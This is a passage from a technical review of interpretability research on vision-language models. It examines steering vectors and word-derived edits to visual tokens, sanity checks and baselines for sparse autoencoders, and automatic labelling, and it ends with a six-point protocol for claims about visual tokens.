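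However, the comparison included only one steering strength for the fixed vectors. Raising $\gamma$ in DACO improved safety but lowered the MMMU score, so weaker fixed vectors might also have kept more accuracy. DACO may also be less fine-grained than its dictionary of 15,000 concepts suggests. It selects an element only if its cosine similarity with the group's average is at least 0.89, so any two elements in a group have a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. Because these directions are so similar, DACO's precision probably comes more from adjusting the strength to the prompt than from choosing among many distinct concepts.

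Luo and colleagues steered the last position of the prompt and the first words of the answer, not the visual tokens. Their results are therefore evidence about how to steer, but not evidence of what the patches contain.

### Can vectors from words change what the model sees?

If a model uses the same concept vectors for images and words, a vector taken from the word "pizza" should also steer visual tokens. *Line of Sight* tested two kinds of vectors taken from words. One was the difference between two class names' rows in the unembedding matrix, and the other was the difference between the names' residual-stream vectors at the layer to be steered. Neither worked better than random vectors.

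Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, seem to have found the opposite. They removed objects from captions with word vectors, using a method called ProjectAway. For a visual token $h$ and the residual-stream vector $t$ of the object's name, they compute

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t \quad \text{if } h \cdot t > 0,$$

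and leave $h$ unchanged otherwise. On 5,000 COCO photographs, this removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions and 83.3% from those of InstructBLIP, when they edited one object at a time.

| | *Line of Sight* | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B |
| Task | Turn one class into another | Delete an object from a caption |
| Layer of the edit | Several | 19 in LLaVA, 1 in InstructBLIP |
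| Layer of the word vector | Same as the edit, or unembedding matrix | 21 in LLaVA, 2 in InstructBLIP |
| Change to each token | Same vector everywhere | In proportion to $h \cdot t$ |
| Random vectors | Yes | Not in the main results |

The two studies disagree much less when the comparison includes real objects. When Jiang and colleagues applied the same edit to objects present in the image, it removed only 6.9% of them in LLaVA and 16.2% in InstructBLIP. For LLaVA they used $\alpha = 3.5$, which turns an inner product of 1 into −2.5, whereas $\alpha = 1$ would only remove the token's component along $t$. The model still mentioned 93% of the real objects after this reversal, so most of the evidence for a visible cat must lie along directions other than the vector for the word "cat".

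Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the evidence. LogitLens gave hallucinated objects lower probabilities in the visual tokens than real ones, so a small change may be enough to remove them. But an unrelated change might also remove a mention that close to the threshold. Switching the procedure for choosing words changed the number of hallucinated objects in 500 of LLaVA's captions from 532 to 618. Projecting out a random word, or a random direction by the same amount, would show how much of the 86% depends on the object's name. Jiang and colleagues also tuned the layers and strength to remove as many hallucinations as possible without losing real objects. Higher strengths produced nonsense.

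Partial sharing could explain both results. Suppose the vector from the word "pizza" has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction that later layers treat as pizza in an image. Adding a word vector of length 1 moves the token by 0.2 in that direction and by 0.98 in others. To match the effect of an image-derived vector of length 1, the word vector would need a length of 5, which would also move the token by 4.9 in irrelevant directions and might well make the output incoherent. Removing a low-confidence mention of a fork takes a much smaller change, which the word vector can make before it seriously damages the output.

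Depth may contribute too. In *Line of Sight*, human raters found more elements with matching image and text meanings in later layers, but steering works best in early ones. By the time word vectors fit the visual tokens, it is mostly too late to change the answer. Jiang and colleagues' best settings for LLaVA were in the middle layers, which fits this explanation and is further evidence that visual tokens still matter at layer 19. InstructBLIP fits less well, because its best edit was at layer 1. Its language model stayed frozen during training, so its connector may produce more word-like vectors from the start.

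The choice of word vector could also have weakened the results in *Line of Sight*. Its residual-stream vectors came from the same layer as the visual tokens. Given the Mid-Layer Leap that Krojer and colleagues found, this may have paired early visual tokens with the wrong stage of text processing. Kravets and colleagues' object edits also used same-layer vectors and mostly failed without the SAE loss, which is consistent with this explanation.

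## Testing the dictionary methods themselves

An SAE produces a dictionary from any set of vectors, even those from an untrained network. Low reconstruction error and labels that fit the features are therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, unless the same method does worse on a control such as an untrained network. Several groups have run such comparisons since 2025, but mostly on language models without images, so applying their results to visual tokens requires some extrapolation.

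### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of text-only models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from Gaussian noise with the original's mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a word token appeared.

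A language model wrote labels for 100 elements per SAE. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the element was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the negative control was near chance. The scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smallest models.

A random network can produce nameable elements because it still gives similar vectors to repeated occurrences of the same word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each element's activation spread across the vocabulary. An element active only on "dog" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on four words has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. So the trained models had more abstract elements, a difference the label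 scores did not reflect.

For visual tokens, a comparable control would keep the vision encoder and connector and randomise only the language model's layers. An SAE would probably still find an element for dogs, because CLIP's output already separates dogs from cars and each layer only adds to the vector it receives. A "dog" element at layer 25 is therefore weak evidence that the language model has computed anything about dogs. Randomising the encoder too would show how many labels depend only on colour and brightness.

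### Dictionaries with random directions

One can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One baseline froze the concept vectors at their random starting values. A second let each vector move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder at its random starting values, which largely fixed when each element would be active.

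These baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on label quality (0.87 versus 0.90), on detecting known concepts from a few elements (0.69 versus 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 versus 0.72). They explained less of the variance (0.79 versus 0.85).

The second baseline still allows substantial learning. If $r$ is the starting vector and $t$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, then $0.8r + 0.6t$ is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$, which is a large learned component in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even when the concept vectors are frozen, the encoder can learn when an element should be active, which is what the element's label describes. The results show that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to validate a dictionary, though ordinary SAEs may still learn something.

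The results of an experiment on artificial data are harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each vector, and gave each SAE 3,200 elements, enough for one per direction. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. In images, the rare directions might represent a road sign or a surgical instrument.

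### Different seeds, different concepts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same element in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 elements shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 elements shared 30%. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones.

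Elements that appeared in more runs had better label scores on average, but an unshared element could also score well. One, whose label described abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A convincing label therefore does not guarantee that the same concept would appear in a second training run.

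Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. used these SAEs for their layer-by-layer comparisons, so repeating the comparisons with SAEs trained from a second seed would be a useful check on the convergence they found near layer 18.

A reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the instability is less damaging. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each element reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most elements reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable elements barely affected reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable elements as stable ones to allow for their lower frequency. The word "substring"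 appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable elements and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

The unstable vectors also covered much the same subspace in each run. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The two runs produce sets of vectors that span exactly the same space, but no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. In such a case, the runs reproduce the space but not the individual concepts in it.

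Seed tests on images have so far used vision encoders or, as in Papadimitriou and colleagues' work, pooled embeddings. Visual tokens inside a language model may behave differently, because many patches are nearly identical and the rest may contain few examples of a rare concept.

### Dictionary size changes the concepts

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found problems with the idea that larger dictionaries approach a complete list of basic concepts. They added elements from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some of these elements lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-element dictionary had an element for "make sure", and no element in the 768-element dictionary had a cosine similarity much above 0.3 with it.

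Large dictionaries have the opposite fault of merging concepts. Suppose images contain three colours and three shapes. Six elements can describe them all, with two active for a blue square. Nine elements, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine if the dictionary is large enough to hold them. A large SAE may therefore return "black dog" where a smaller one returns "black" and "dog" separately, even though the model is the same.

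Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the concept vectors of the first to separate merged concepts. It described each vector with about four broader elements and explained 55% of the variance. "Albert Einstein" split into elements for science, famous people and Germany, but also one element for both electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Zhao and colleagues' two-level SAE for images uses a similar idea. Counts of visual or multimodal concepts, such as those in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

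### Anchoring concepts to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a remedy for instability and tested it on vision models. They first summarise the training data with 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then restrict the dictionary to

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centres. The correction $\Lambda$ has a small maximum size. An ordinary SAE can place a concept vector anywhere, including far from any real token.

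They compared dictionaries of 2,000 concepts for DINOv2. Stability here is the average cosine between runs after the best one-to-one matching:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Semi-NMF, which Parekh and colleagues chose for CoX-LMM, is very stable but reconstructs poorly at this scale. The archetypal SAE does well on both measures.

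Part of the stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so runs that share the same centres start with the same dictionary. A dictionary can also be stable across runs and still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues tested accuracy on collages of known objects, using one dictionary element per kind of object. Archetypal SAEs identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with roughly 81% for ordinary SAEs. This is good evidence for the method in vision encoders. Inside a language model, the large groups of near-identical patches could occupy many of the cluster centres, so one would probably have to remove duplicates first.

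### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries, even if imperfect, are the best tool available. It used Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts at each of four layers, all taken from Gemma Scope's automatic labels. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, a language model rated how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2.

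| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, element with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, element chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. Choosing the SAE element using labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels or a poor choice of element explain much of the SAE's deficit. Wu and colleagues also attribute the deficit partly to the automatic labels. But choosing a better element didn't improve steering. The probe detected concepts well but steered worse than the SAE, which is another sign that detecting a concept and steering it can require different directions.

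Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the SAEs needed better labels. They matched elements to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums the selected elements came close to the published LoRA score but stayed below prompting. However, the LoRA score was measured on Wu and colleagues' concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler Stack Exchange topics than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. Keeping only the best matches also tests whether *some* elements steer well, whereas a user usually starts with a particular concept.

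Results on practical detection tasks are similarly unfavourable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also showed that simpler methods could match SAEs' apparent successes at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

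All these comparisons use text and start from a concept already named, so they provide less evidence about how well dictionaries find concepts that nobody thought to look for. ImageNet classes and labelled colours would allow the same comparison of an SAE, a probe and a difference of averages on visual tokens.

### What the unexplained remainder can contain

Reconstruction error weights every direction by its variance, but the model may rely on a direction with very little. Suppose visual tokens have a total variance of 200, and along one direction $p$ of length 1 they have the value +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half. An SAE that ignores $p$ loses only 0.5% of the variance. But the remainder gives

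$$p \cdot (h - \hat h) = \pm 1,$$

which reveals the correct side every time. A later layer can use this signal by giving $p$ a large weight.

Sparsity makes such losses likely. Every patch has a row and a column, so encoding each with its own element would take two active elements per token. If only six can be active, as in one of Zhao and colleagues' SAEs, position would use a third of them. Fine detail, such as one letter on a distant sign, affects so few patches that omitting it barely changes the training loss. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

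One check is to train a probe for position or small text on $h - \hat h$. If the probe succeeds, the dictionary has missed some decodable information. Another check is to replace $h$ with $\hat h$ and test the model on questions that require knowing locations or reading text, since average accuracy on easy questions may hardly change.

The remainder also affects steering. Jørgensen and Hansen add it back after changing the activations:

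$$\hat h_{\text{new}} = \hat h(c_{\text{new}}) + (h - \hat h).$$

Zhang and colleagues' clamping experiments omit this step, so the output can change because the model has lost the remainder. When the aim is to delete a concept, however, restoring the remainder can leave part of that concept in place. If the SAE captures only 70% of a token's component along "cat", setting the element to zero leaves the other 30%, and the model may still mention the cat.

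### Why automatic labels are unreliable

In most large studies, language models both write the labels and check them, so the writer and the checker can make the same mistake. Leask and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to match the labels of broader elements to the label of the element they described. It chose correctly from five options 73% of the time, where chance is 20%. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the labels, so the result is better evidence that the labels fit each other than that they fit the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a judge can also be too harsh. The AxBench judge sometimes gave zero to a text that clearly contained the intended topic.

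Labels also tend to come from the patches where an element is most active. For example, an element might be active on 1,000 patches, strongly on 200 that show dogs and weakly on 800 that show brown carpet or wood. The five strongest examples would suggest the label "dog", which is wrong for 80% of the patches where the element is active. Weak activations can matter when there are many of them. A fairer test samples patches from the whole range of activation and includes inactive patches, which can also reveal dogs on which the element is inactive.

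Some visual concepts have no convenient name. Fel and colleagues found elements in DINOv2 for the edges of petals, for the shadows of dogs, and for barbers but not their customers. A labelling model might call these "flower", "dog" and "barber shop". Each label would fit the photographs and probably pass a CLIP comparison, but it would describe the wrong part of the picture. Layouts such as "underneath" are even harder to name, because the patches may have no object or colour in common. For such concepts, a set of marked patches, shown with similar patches where the element is inactive, is a better description than a phrase.

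### A protocol for claims about visual tokens

These tests suggest six checks. The main studies of visual tokens each omit several of them.

1. **Shuffle the images.** Judge the same labels against another picture. Krojer and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues report no such control, while Parekh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used weaker ones.
2. **Randomise the weights.** Keep the encoder and connector, randomise the language model's layers and repeat the analysis. Apparently none of these five groups did so. Krojer and colleagues' test of a barely trained connector comes closest.
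3. **Use several seeds.** Train at least three dictionaries, and report which concepts or subspaces recur. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* draws all its concepts from one SAE, and the Gemma Scope studies depend on a single starting seed.
4. **Include a simple baseline.** Give a probe and a difference of averages the same labelled tokens as the dictionary. *Line of Sight* has all three methods, but it chose its SAE elements to reproduce the difference vectors, so the methods never compete.
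5. **Report image tokens separately.** Error, sparsity and labels should each have their own figures for visual tokens. The results of Gallifant and colleagues, and those of Zhao and colleagues for LLaVA, aren't clearly about visual tokens alone.
6. **Intervene, with a matched random vector.** Change the concept at the visual positions over a range of strengths, and repeat with random vectors of the same length. *Line of Sight* does this for its steering vectors. Kravets and colleagues' object edits and Zhang and colleagues' clamping lack the random comparison, and Venhoff and colleagues' evidence includes no intervention on individual concepts.
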